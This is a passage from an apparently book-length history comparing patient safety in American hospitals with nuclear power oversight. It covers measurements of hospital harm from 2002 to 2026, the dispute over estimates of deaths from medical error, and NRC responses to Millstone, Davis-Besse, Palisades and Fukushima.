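Cincinnati Children's also belonged to a group of eight children's hospitals in Ohio that began working together on safety in 2009. In 2012 they opened the group to hospitals in other states, under the name Solutions for Patient Safety. The chief executives agreed that they would not compete on safety. The hospitals could still compete for patients, staff and donations, but each would share its figures on harm and its methods of preventing it.

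*Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety Collaborative Impact on Hospital-Acquired Harm* (Lyren et al., 2017) reports results from 33 hospitals. Eight of nine common kinds of harm became less frequent, by between 9 and 71 per cent. The rate of serious safety events, averaged over 12 months, fell by half, from 0.82 to 0.41 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. All the hospitals belonged to the network, so the study had no comparison group. Given the results of Matching Michigan, it would be rash to credit the network with the whole fall.

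The agreement matters because hospitals can be rivals, which nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly were not. Children's hospitals were well placed to try it because there are few of them, many are the only one in their city, and their leaders know each other. Two general hospitals in the same city would find it harder to promise never to advertise a lower infection rate.

### Peer evaluation comes to two hospitals

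Pronovost came to think that hospitals also needed peer evaluation of the kind WANO arranged for nuclear plants. *Improving Healthcare Quality through Organisational Peer-to-Peer Assessment* (Pronovost and Hudson, 2012) proposed that hospitals invite experienced staff from other hospitals to assess them in confidence. Government inspectors and accreditors already visited hospitals, but staff had good reason to hide problems from them. Staff might be more open with visitors who did the same work and had no power to punish anyone.

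*Improving Health Care Quality and Patient Safety Through Peer-to-Peer Assessment* (Mort et al., 2017) describes a trial of peer-to-peer assessment at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Visiting assessors interviewed leaders and front-line staff and watched care on the wards. They assessed how each hospital managed safety overall and how it dealt with two particular kinds of harm. Both hospitals received the reports well and made plans to improve.

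The pilot showed that such visits are possible, but it did not measure whether they prevent injuries. Both hospitals had volunteered, and they were among the most admired in the United States. A hospital with leaders as defensive as Peach Bottom's would probably not have invited the visitors.

### Why hospitals never formed an INPO

The United States has too many hospitals for their chief executives to gather in one room each year and hear everybody's grade. More importantly, hospitals, unlike nuclear companies, have little to fear from one another's mistakes. After Dana-Farber gave Betsy Lehman a fatal overdose, patients did not stop going to other cancer hospitals, and some may have gone to them instead of Dana-Farber. The threat of closure is also weaker for hospitals, because shutting a town's only hospital may do more harm than leaving it open, while shutting a reactor raises customers'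 electricity bills.

René Amalberti, a French doctor who had also worked on aviation safety, thought a more basic difficulty was how doctors see their work. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) argues that medicine already had much the same safety tools as nuclear power and the airlines, but differed in how much of its freedom and traditions it would give up to become safer. The paper lists five changes that doctors and hospitals would have to accept.

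The first is a limit on what people may attempt. An airline cancels a flight when the weather is too bad, but a hospital that is short of staff usually keeps admitting patients. The second is less autonomy, so that professionals follow common procedures and think about how their choices affect everyone else's work. The third is that professionals become interchangeable. Airline passengers expect any pilot to fly the plane in the same way, but patients choose surgeons by reputation, and surgeons build careers on being better than their colleagues.

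The fourth change is for senior leaders to decide which protections are worth having, because otherwise each profession and department will add the ones that suit it. The last is to simplify by removing old safety rules, which accumulate until a new one can add more confusion than protection.

This argument rests on comparing industries, and nobody has tested it by removing the barriers one by one. But it fits what happened when hospitals borrowed methods from others. Hospitals readily bought carts and printed checklists. They had much more trouble letting nurses stop doctors, which takes away some of the doctors' autonomy, and many English units left out this part of Keystone. Anaesthetists, who had become safer earlier than other specialists, had also gone further in accepting common standards, and patients seldom choose them by name.

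Amalberti and his colleagues did not think that all of medicine could or should become as safe as flying. Anaesthetising a healthy patient was already very safe, but an emergency operation on someone close to death never will be, and a surgeon who refused to take risks would leave some patients to die. Doctors also disagree about what counts as an error, and hospitals have to train beginners and cope with staff shortages while the public demands more care. A nuclear company can shut down a reactor it thinks may be unsafe and buy electricity elsewhere, but a hospital with too few nurses for the night still has to care for the patients already in its beds.

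## Whether hospital patients became safer, 2002–2026

A programme can prevent infections in a hundred intensive care units without much changing the total number of patients injured in American hospitals. To learn whether hospitals as a whole became safer, researchers would have to count every kind of injury in the same way for many years, and nobody has done this with enough patients to be sure. Some common injuries very probably became rarer in the 2010s, but about a quarter of the patients in the most thorough reviews were still harmed in some way at the end of the decade.

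### Three ways to count harm

The cheapest way to measure patient harm is to count the reports that staff file, but hospitals miss about half of it even when they also search their own records. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the inspector general's 2025 review, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, and that teaching hospitals missed more than others.

Researchers can also search billing records. Hospitals give every diagnosis a code to get paid, and some codes suggest an injury, such as a pressure sore or a blood clot after surgery. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a set of these called Patient Safety Indicators. They cover millions of patients at little cost, but they often flag patients who weren't injured. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) cites a review in which, for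 all but one of the indicators, more than a fifth of the flagged patients had not suffered the injury. Trends are also hard to interpret because hospitals change how they record diagnoses.

The most thorough method is to read patients' medical records in two stages, as the Harvard researchers did in New York. Nurses first look for warning signs, now called "triggers", such as a very low blood sugar result or a sudden transfer to intensive care. For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), nurses and a second set of checkers flagged 244 of 834 hospital stays. The inspector general's office added 149 more because the patients had returned to hospital within 30 days, and doctors read all 393 records in full.

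Record review finds far more harm than the other methods, but it is slow, so samples are usually small. Its results also depend on what the reviewers count. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of such studies, found that the share of admissions with at least one injury ranged from 7 to 69 per cent, and the share of injuries judged preventable from 7 to 93 per cent. Differences between hospitals and patients can hardly explain such wide ranges.

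Even within one study, the share of patients counted as harmed depends heavily on the definition of harm. HHS OIG found that 25 per cent of Medicare patients were harmed. About half of them suffered only temporary harm that needed treatment but did not prolong their stay, such as low blood sugar that staff corrected promptly. Without those patients the figure is 12 per cent. The New York researchers left out most such cases, which is one reason they found injuries in only 3.7 per cent of patients. The gap between 3.7 and 25 per cent therefore does not mean that hospitals became more dangerous.

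### Did harm fall?

*Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010) was the first large attempt to measure a trend after *To Err Is Human*. It found that the rate of harm in ten North Carolina hospitals hardly changed from 2002 to 2007. The researchers, led by the paediatrician Christopher Landrigan, chose the state because its hospitals had shown a particularly strong commitment to safety, according to Infection Control Today. Nurses reviewed about 100 randomly chosen admissions each quarter, 2,341 in all, and found 25 harms for every 100 admissions. About 18 per cent of patients were harmed, some more than once.

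The hospitals' own nurses produced that result. A second team, of outside nurses, reviewed the same kinds of records, and by their count preventable harm fell by about 8 per cent a year. That would be a fall of about a third between 2002 and 2007, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement than against a moderate one. It also ended before many hospitals had joined national infection programmes or begun using the surgical checklist.

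The inspector general then carried out two national reviews. In October 2008, 27 per cent of a sample of 780 Medicare patients suffered harm, and in October 2018, 25 per cent of 770 did. Doctors judged 44 per cent of the harms preventable in the first review and 43 per cent in the second. The samples were too small to show whether the rate of harm had changed. A simple calculation from the sample sizes gives a range for the change from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about two.

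HHS OIG also warned that the two groups were not quite alike. The share of Medicare patients with chronic kidney disease had risen from 12.3 to 24.5 per cent, and most of the other long-term illnesses that Medicare tracks had become more common too. Sicker patients are easier to injure, and the reviewers had also begun to count more cases in which staff failed to give care that a patient needed. If hospitals kept the rate level despite both changes, their care may have improved.

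A much larger study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2022 and summarised by Healthcare Dive, found clear progress. Staff trained to extract data from medical records looked for the same 21 kinds of harm every year, in a total of 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals.

| Reason for admission | Harms per 1,000 patients, 2010 | Harms per 1,000 patients, 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | −36% |
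| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | −31% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | −39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | −36% |
| All other conditions | 70 (in 2012) | 70 | None |

After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers found that the rate fell by 5 to 7 per cent a year in the first four groups and by about 3 per cent a year in the last. The size of the sample and the fixed list make this the best evidence that hospitals became safer. But the list leaves out many kinds of harm. An editorial published with the study pointed out that it counted harm from only three groups of drugs: digoxin (a heart drug), drugs that lower blood sugar, and drugs that prevent clots. It would have missed delirium caused by an opioid, for example.

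The last of these studies, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found harm in 23.6 per cent. This is close to the Medicare figure, although the patients included younger adults. But the reviewers judged 22.7 per cent of the injuries preventable, about half the share in the Medicare review. Preventable injuries occurred in 6.8 per cent of admissions, and serious preventable injuries in 1 per cent. The insurance organisations of Harvard's hospitals paid for the study.

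### Fewer infections, but still a lot of harm

The large JAMA study and the trigger reviews can both be right, because hospitals worked hardest on harms that make up a small part of the total. Infections accounted for about 11 or 12 per cent of the harm in both the Medicare and the Massachusetts reviews. If hospitals had halved their infections by 2018, there would once have been 111 injuries for every 100 that reviewers found that year. Total harm would have fallen by about a tenth, and reviews of fewer than 800 patients cannot detect a change that small.

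Drugs caused the largest share of harm, 43 per cent in the Medicare review and 39 per cent in Massachusetts. These injuries are harder to track than infections. A laboratory can identify bacteria in a patient's blood, but someone has to judge whether an old man's confusion came from his painkiller or his illness. David Bates, who led the Massachusetts study, told The Hospitalist that the country had lacked good ongoing estimates of all kinds of harm.

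Financial penalties also focused hospitals' attention on a narrow set of injuries. Medicare has two lists of conditions for which it pays hospitals less if patients acquire them during their stay. HHS OIG found that one list covered 5 per cent of the harms in its 2018 sample and the other covered 2 per cent. A hospital could therefore avoid every penalty and still have nearly as many injured patients as before.

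It is fair to conclude that many patients were safer from certain injuries in 2019 than in 2010. Total harm probably also fell a little, since there is no sign that other injuries increased to replace the ones hospitals prevented, but none of these studies could show that it did.

### How many deaths?

The best-known figures for medical error are estimates of how many people it kills. The Institute of Medicine's estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year was the standard figure until *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) put the number at 251,454. That would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States, after heart disease and cancer.

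Martin Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, and Michael Daniel, a research fellow there, averaged the death rates from four earlier studies and multiplied the result by the 35.4 million admissions to American hospitals in 2013.

| Where the rate came from | Patients or admissions | Deaths linked to harm from care | Preventable deaths as a share of admissions | Implied deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
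| HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings | 37 million | Estimated from billing codes | 0.71% | 251,454 |
| The inspector general's 2008 Medicare review | 838 | 12 | 0.62% | 219,579 |
| Three large hospitals, 2004 | 795 | 9 | 1.13% | 400,201 |
| Ten North Carolina hospitals, 2002–2007 | 2,341 | 14 | 0.38% | 134,581 |
| Average of the four rates | | | 0.71% | 251,454 |

Three of the four rates are based on a total of 35 deaths. The average also gives a study of 795 patients the same weight as one of 37 million. The smaller study, which found nine deaths at three hospitals, contributes 40 per cent of the final figure, partly because Makary and Daniel treated all nine as preventable. Without that study, the estimate falls to about 202,000.

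Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths* also identifies apparent copying mistakes. For example, Makary and Daniel's table lists 14 preventable deaths in North Carolina, but the original study reported nine. This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because they then multiplied the 14 by 63 per cent, the share of harms that were preventable, which gives about nine.

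Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods raise more serious objections. Makary and Daniel's estimate, like the Institute of Medicine's, relied mostly on studies of injuries, which stated no method for deciding whether an injury had caused a later death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe an intensive care patient with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic he was known to be allergic to. Doctors change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The rash was preventable, but it probably did not kill him. Billing codes have the same problem. Patients who catch an infection in hospital are often those who were already most likely to die, so it is easy to blame the infection for deaths from the original illness.

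Makary and Daniel also applied rates from older patients to patients of all ages. About a tenth of American hospital stays are for births, and newborns are far less likely to die than the Medicare patients in the inspector general's sample. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the estimate implies that error kills more than a third of them, which few doctors who treat dying patients would believe.

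A more direct method is to start with patients who died and have doctors judge whether better care would probably have saved them. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) combined eight studies of this kind, covering 12,503 deaths. Reviewers judged 3.1 per cent of the deaths more likely than not to have been preventable. At that rate, about 22,000 deaths a year in American hospitals would be preventable. Only about 7,150 of those patients would otherwise have been expected to live more than three months.

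This estimate has weaknesses too. All eight studies came from Europe or Canada. Reviewers often disagreed about individual deaths, and they could judge only what was in the file. A missed diagnosis is unlikely to appear there without an autopsy, and hospitals now perform few autopsies. Shojania himself has estimated that about 5 per cent of deaths in American hospitals involved a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. Other biases, including hindsight, push the eight studies' estimate up. Six of the studies also included errors made before the patient reached hospital.

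Death certificates are of little help in measuring patient safety because doctors seldom write on them that treatment killed the patient. *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (Oura and Sajantila, 2022) found that certificates listed an injury from care as the underlying cause of 0.24 per cent of deaths between 1999 and 2019, which is far below the true share. Deaths recorded this way rose by nearly 16 per cent a year after 2014, but a change in what doctors write could cause such a rise even if care stayed the same.

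The figure of 250,000 is therefore almost certainly wrong. The best estimate for deaths caused by hospital care is in the low tens of thousands. Shojania gave Healthy Debate (2019) a range of 15,000 to 35,000. Nobody has a good estimate for deaths caused by care in clinics, nursing homes or patients' homes, which all these studies largely leave out. The drop from 98,000 to 22,000 does not show that hospitals saved 76,000 lives a year, because the two figures come from different methods.

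In 2017, Kevin Kavanagh, a doctor and patient advocate, and his colleagues defended an estimate of about 200,000 deaths a year. They argued that hospitals should have to produce the data to show that their care is safe. Even 25,000 deaths, they said, would mean about five a year at every American hospital, a record no airline could survive (Medical Xpress, 2017). They have a point about who should collect the data, but exaggerated figures also do harm. Shojania and Dixon-Woods worry that doctors who cannot believe the number will stop listening to people who work on safety. Concentrating on deaths also draws attention away from injuries that rarely kill, such as pressure sores and most drug errors.

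### Do better survey scores mean less harm?

Many hospitals regularly survey their staff about safety, often with a questionnaire that AHRQ has offered free since 2004. If a good safety culture prevents injuries, hospitals whose staff answer more positively should injure fewer patients.

There is some evidence that hospitals with better safety cultures injure fewer patients. In 2009 Sara Singer and her colleagues compared staff surveys at 91 American hospitals with the Patient Safety Indicators, which use billing records to count injuries that care may have caused. Hospitals with better survey scores had somewhat fewer of these injuries. The link held for the answers of front-line staff but not for those of senior managers, so a chief executive who wants to know how safe the hospital is may learn more from nurses than from other executives.

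A study like this cannot show whether the culture prevented the injuries. Staff who rarely see a patient harmed have good reason to call their hospital safe, so low harm may produce high scores. A well-funded hospital can also hire enough nurses, which makes staff happier with their workplace and protects patients. Billing codes add uncertainty because they miss so much harm. Staff reports would be a worse measure, since Edmondson found that nurses on better-led wards recorded more of their errors.

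Following the same hospital over time helps only a little. Cincinnati Children's eventually improved on both counts, but it had changed several routines at once. Researchers could in principle improve the culture at randomly chosen hospitals and compare them with the rest, but almost anything that changes a culture also changes how people work, and the new routines might protect patients whatever staff felt about them. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that patients are safer, though a low score is still a good reason to find out what worries front-line staff.

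### The pandemic

Covid-19 undid some of the progress against infections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found about 24 per cent more central-line infections in 2020 than it would have expected from hospitals' 2019 performance. The rate rose again in 2021 but had fallen close to its pre-pandemic level by 2023. Infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, fell in 2020, perhaps because staff cleaned their hands and equipment more often.

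Hospitals had more very sick patients than their intensive care units could hold. These patients needed central lines for longer, and many of the nurses looking after them were new to the unit. Staff limited their visits to patients' rooms to avoid infection, so they had fewer chances to notice a dirty dressing. The five practices from Michigan work only if staff have time to carry them out. The quick recovery suggests that the habits survived but depended on adequate staffing.

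None of the large record reviews covers any year after 2019, so the pandemic's effect on other kinds of harm is much less clear.

### Federal policy since 2020

Medicare has more influence over hospitals than any safety agency, because it pays for so much of their work. From 2025 it required them to report on a "patient safety structural measure", a set of statements about how they manage safety, grouped into five areas. A hospital earns a point for an area only if it can agree with every statement in it. One statement is that safety takes up at least a fifth of the board's regular agenda, and another is that the hospital surveys its staff about safety culture.

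This measure resembles the questions INSAG wrote after Chernobyl, since it covers what leaders do and not only how staff feel. But hospitals report their own answers, and a hospital could easily put safety on its board's agenda without changing much else. According to the Missouri Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Structural Measures*, hospitals submitted their answers for 2025 in the spring of 2026, and Medicare planned to publish the scores that October. A hospital that does not answer loses part of its annual payment increase, while one that answers but scores badly faces only bad publicity.

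Government inspectors could check whether the answers are true. In July 2025 the HHS inspector general recommended that Medicare have its inspectors prioritize an existing rule requiring hospitals to track injuries and learn from them. Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in November, though nothing had been done.

That same month CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, gave safety more weight in the star ratings it publishes for patients. Hospitals in the worst quarter for safety can no longer receive five stars, and in later years they will automatically lose a star. Mondaq reports that, based on 2024 figures, the first rule would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the second 459. The automatic penalty will be harder for hospitals to ignore, but because it depends on rank, a quarter of them will always be at risk of it, even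 if every hospital improves.

Public grades can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades hospitals, gave 900 hospitals an A and three an F in November 2026. Montana's share of A grades had dropped from 44.4 to 22.2 per cent since the spring. Those percentages would fit a drop from four A grades to two among nine hospitals, which is weak evidence about the safety of care across a state.

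AHRQ was supposed to provide better measurements by building a national system for counting harm from medical records. But in 2022 HHS OIG found that hospitals still had to enter the data by hand and that AHRQ had not published any results from the system. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge AHRQ with its planning office, and it laid off many of the agency's staff soon afterwards. AHRQ also maintains the Patient Safety Indicators and the culture survey, and oversees the organisations that receive hospitals' confidential error reports. If this work lapses, it will become harder to tell whether hospitals are getting safer.

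Some campaigners want a National Patient Safety Board, modelled on the body that investigates American plane crashes. The board would study the causes of harm and recommend remedies without punishing anyone. In 2022 and 2024, members of Congress introduced bills to create one, but neither passed. England has had a national investigator of this kind since 2017.

Plane crash investigators can examine every major accident because there are few of them and nobody can hide one. A patient safety board would have to choose among a vast number of injuries, and if it relied on hospitals' reports, it would not hear of the half that hospitals miss. It would probably do the most good if it also had the money and legal power to review a large sample of medical records every year, so that the country had a count of harm that did not depend on hospitals noticing it.

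## Lapses and looser inspection in nuclear power, 1996–2026

American nuclear operators had a consistent national count of things going wrong, which hospitals lack. By the mid-1990s, plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns (scrams) than ten years earlier and ran for more of the year. But a plant can have few scrams while its managers punish people who report problems or its staff get used to a leak. Both happened over the next few years, at plants that INPO and the NRC regularly inspected.

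### Retaliation at Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. When workers refuel a reactor, they move the used fuel into a pool of water, which has to carry away the heat from the fuel's radioactive decay. The rules for Unit 1 were based on workers waiting 250 hours after shutdown before moving all the fuel. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, found that they sometimes began after 65 hours. This shortened the time the plant stood idle, but the pool's cooling system might not have removed enough heat if part of it had failed.

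Galatis's supervisors denied for 18 months that there was a problem. He eventually went to the NRC, whose staff had known about the practice for years. He said that the company harassed him for persisting. The NRC had already fined the company $100,000 in 1993 for harassing another engineer, Paul Blanch.

Time put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors had stopped, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any could restart. An NRC team that reviewed ten years of complaints from Millstone workers concluded that managers had not tolerated dissent and that the NRC itself had often handled the complaints badly. In October the NRC ordered the company to hire outsiders to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. Two reactors restarted, one in 1998 and the other in 1999, and the third never did.

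*Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, by the economist Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, traces the decline to the company's decision to cut costs as it prepared to compete in the electricity market. This would help explain the retaliation, since an engineer who reports a fault is usually asking managers to spend money. The company could fix the fuel pool fairly easily, but the faults that other engineers noticed and didn't report were a bigger problem because nobody could count them.

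### A regulator under attack from both sides

After Millstone, the NRC began enforcing all its rules strictly. Its inspector general complained in 1997 that this drew attention to matters of little importance for safety, while GAO complained the same year that the agency let companies leave real deficiencies uncorrected. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, describes how Congress saw the agency as both too harsh and too lenient.

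The companies had some grounds for complaint. In a 1994 survey by consultants the companies had hired, 41 per cent of plant employees reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not comply with its requests. An inspector who demands more than the rules require can also take engineers away from more serious work. At a Senate hearing in July 1998, Republican senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most important risks and on results. According to The Nation, whose account is hostile to the industry, the agency's fines had dropped sharply by the late 1990s.

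In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which it still uses. Every plant gets the same baseline inspections. The NRC grades inspectors' findings by colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red, and companies report indicators such as the number of scrams. Plants with worse results get more inspections. Both the industry and a prominent critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new system as more consistent than the old one. But it could direct extra inspectors to a plant only after somebody had recognised a problem there, and nobody had recognised the problem at Davis-Besse.

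### A hole in the reactor lid

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose relief valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a tube that passed through the lid of the reactor. As they withdrew the cutting machine, the tube tipped sideways because much of the steel that should have held it was gone. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the full thickness of the steel, more than six and a half inches. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining wasn't designed to do that, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

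GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the core would probably have melted unless the emergency cooling worked.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water seeped out through a crack in one of the tubes in the lid. Escaping water turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid does little harm, but tests had shown that wet acid could eat through as much as four inches of steel in a year. A leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure could supply that acid.

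Engineers had foreseen almost exactly this. After similar tubes cracked at a French plant in 1991, American companies studied the danger and told the NRC that staff inspecting a plant would see the acid long before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed in 1993. It also encouraged the companies to install better leak detectors, but none did.

This reasoning assumed that people would treat acid on the lid as a warning. But at plants like Davis-Besse, joints above the lid often leaked too, so staff had a harmless explanation for the acid, as the operators at Three Mile Island had for their hot drainpipe. During refuelling in April 2000, the company showed the NRC's resident inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. Acid had also been clogging the plant's air monitors. The inspector did not realise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them to colleagues who might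 have understood them. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted on such a report only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

The NRC also rated FirstEnergy, the owner, a "good performer" throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding, so the agency sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. A safety culture can decay when a good record makes people less suspicious, because they then look less closely and find less, which keeps the record good.

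### The postponed inspection

The NRC nearly forced the discovery two months earlier. In 2001 engineers at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of the tubes in a reactor lid. Such a crack could make a tube break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of December. By late November every other reactor of the same make had found some cracking.

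FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002, because a thorough inspection required shutting down the plant. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for such a decision and used rules written for changes to a plant's licence. The NRC underestimated the risk, and even its low estimate was above the level it generally accepted. It did not explain its decision for more than a year. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

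In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former employees. The false information partly excuses the NRC's decision in November 2001, but not its failure to act during the years when it had seen rust and acid for itself.

INPO had been evaluating the plant and had not found the damage either. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported on a confidential INPO analysis, leaked to the New York Times, that blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. The diagnosis was probably right, and FirstEnergy's own inquiry reached a similar one, but INPO made it only after the hole had been found. Its evaluators were good at judging how people worked, but they may have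 found it harder to spot a fault that the plant's staff had learned to ignore.

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable and made 51 recommendations. Senior managers accepted all but two. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. Outside assessors then checked its safety culture every year, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

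### How the NRC began to inspect culture

GAO wanted the NRC to find better ways to detect deterioration at plants, including ways to assess their safety culture. The NRC disagreed at first, but later in 2004 the commissioners told their staff to include safety culture in inspections, and the changes took effect in 2006.

Since then, inspectors who find a fault have also had to consider its cause. They might label a finding to show that staff had not followed up earlier warnings, or had gone ahead with a job they were unsure how to do. If the same label keeps appearing, the NRC raises the pattern with the company. It can ask a plant with more serious problems for an independent assessment of its safety culture, and it assesses the culture at the worst plants itself.

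In June 2011 the NRC published a policy statement that defined nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals are committed to putting safety ahead of competing goals. It described nine traits of a healthy culture:

- leaders who show in their decisions that safety matters
- prompt identification and correction of problems
- personal responsibility for safety
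- careful planning and control of work
- continuous learning
- freedom to raise concerns
- good communication about safety
- trust and respect
- a questioning attitude

The statement sets out what the NRC expects, but it is not a regulation, so the NRC cannot fine a company for lacking a questioning attitude. It can, however, fine a company that punishes a worker for reporting a safety problem. Much of its work on culture concerns cases in between, where staff are afraid to speak up but nobody has proved that a manager broke the law.

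### The letter to Palisades

Palisades, a plant in Michigan, closed in 2022. Its new owner, Holtec, has been preparing to restart it, which no company had tried with a plant already being decommissioned. In July 2026 the NRC sent three inspectors there because routine inspections and other sources had suggested that some staff might be afraid to raise concerns. The inspectors interviewed employees, read records and watched people work, finishing in early September.

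In a letter to Holtec on 13 October, published with its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026), the NRC said that most people at Palisades felt free to raise safety concerns. But it found a chilled work environment, which it defines as one that inhibits a group of employees from reporting safety or regulatory concerns, in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. Managers could have learned of the problem from the plant's own systems for recording faults and employees' concerns, and their response so far had not worked.

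The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have independent specialists assess the two departments. Holtec had 30 days to send a plan explaining how it would choose the specialists, whether it would look for the same problem elsewhere in the plant, and how it would measure improvement. The inspectors had found no violation, so the NRC made requests instead of imposing penalties. But it published the letter, and public criticism is harder for a company to ignore, as Philadelphia Electric discovered in 1988.

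The agency also said that the problem would not affect the restart, because other people checked the two departments' work and staff throughout the plant followed procedures. That reasoning is a little complacent. A quality assurance department exists to find other people's mistakes, so it is one of the worst places in a nuclear company for people to hold back concerns. In the same week, the NRC approved a plan for retrieving a fuel assembly that had tipped over at the plant. The restart was continuing (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*).

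The NRC was already looking into the safety culture among Palisades' security officers in 2014. Michigan Public (2014) reported that one former guard told regulators at a meeting that managers kept promising change but nothing changed. A former colleague believed the company had fired her for complaining about excessive overtime, among other things. The plant's owner and many of its staff have since changed, and the new complaints come from other departments, so the two episodes may be largely unrelated.

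### Surveys, owners and performance

In its policy, the NRC assumes that plants with healthier cultures are safer. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes tested this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014). They surveyed 2,876 employees at 63 plants, nearly all of those in the country, and compared each plant's answers with measures of its performance. Plants whose employees described a healthier culture tended to perform better in the same year. There was weaker evidence that they also performed better the following year.

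The survey was a more thorough test than most hospitals have had, because it covered almost a whole industry. Like the hospital studies, it did not show which caused which, as the three researchers acknowledged. They also came from the NRC and INPO, which both had an interest in the answer. The survey is probably good enough for inspectors to use in choosing which plants to ask about, but it could not have revealed a hole in a reactor lid.

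Another fear about culture was that owners who wanted profits would neglect safety. From the late 1990s, electricity companies with regulated prices sold or transferred about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes at the others over the same period. Her measures included fires, unplanned events that could start an accident, serious violations and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales and transfers, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors produced considerably more electricity.

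The result makes sense, because owners who sold power at market prices had good reason to prevent faults that stop a reactor. But corrosion in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse went on for years without stopping the plant, and inspecting for it would have required a shutdown. Nobody can tell from a few years of data whether a change of ownership made a very rare accident slightly more likely, so Hausman's findings are most reassuring about everyday safety. Traditional regulated companies could cut costs too, as Northeast Utilities did at Millstone.

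### Fukushima and the captured regulator

At Millstone and Davis-Besse the regulator was slow but could eventually keep a plant closed against its owner's wishes. Japan's regulator had become too close to the companies to do the same. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three reactors that were running shut down as they should. Then a tsunami about 15 metres high topped a seawall just over 5 metres high and flooded the basements that housed the emergency generators and batteries. The operators could not remove the decay heat, and three cores melted. About 154,000 people had to leave their homes.

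The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* assigns the operators only a small part of the blame. Before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had repeatedly ignored estimates, some from its own experts, that the plant's seawall was too low. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was "clearly 'manmade'" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

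The commission's report explains what this collusion involved. In the early 1990s, regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, which later destroyed the reactors. They decided it was too unlikely, then asked the companies to write the justification for not preparing. The regulators also knew about precautions the NRC had ordered after the September 2001 terrorist attacks to keep reactors cool if an attack destroyed their usual systems. They did not pass these on to TEPCO, and the commission thought the accident might have been preventable if they had.

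An earlier scandal had shown how hard it was to challenge this arrangement. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks in equipment at Fukushima. Officials let TEPCO learn who he was and left it to investigate itself. Two years later the company admitted that it had falsified records for years, and its leaders resigned. The regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest that the United States had tried to end in 1974 when it created the NRC.

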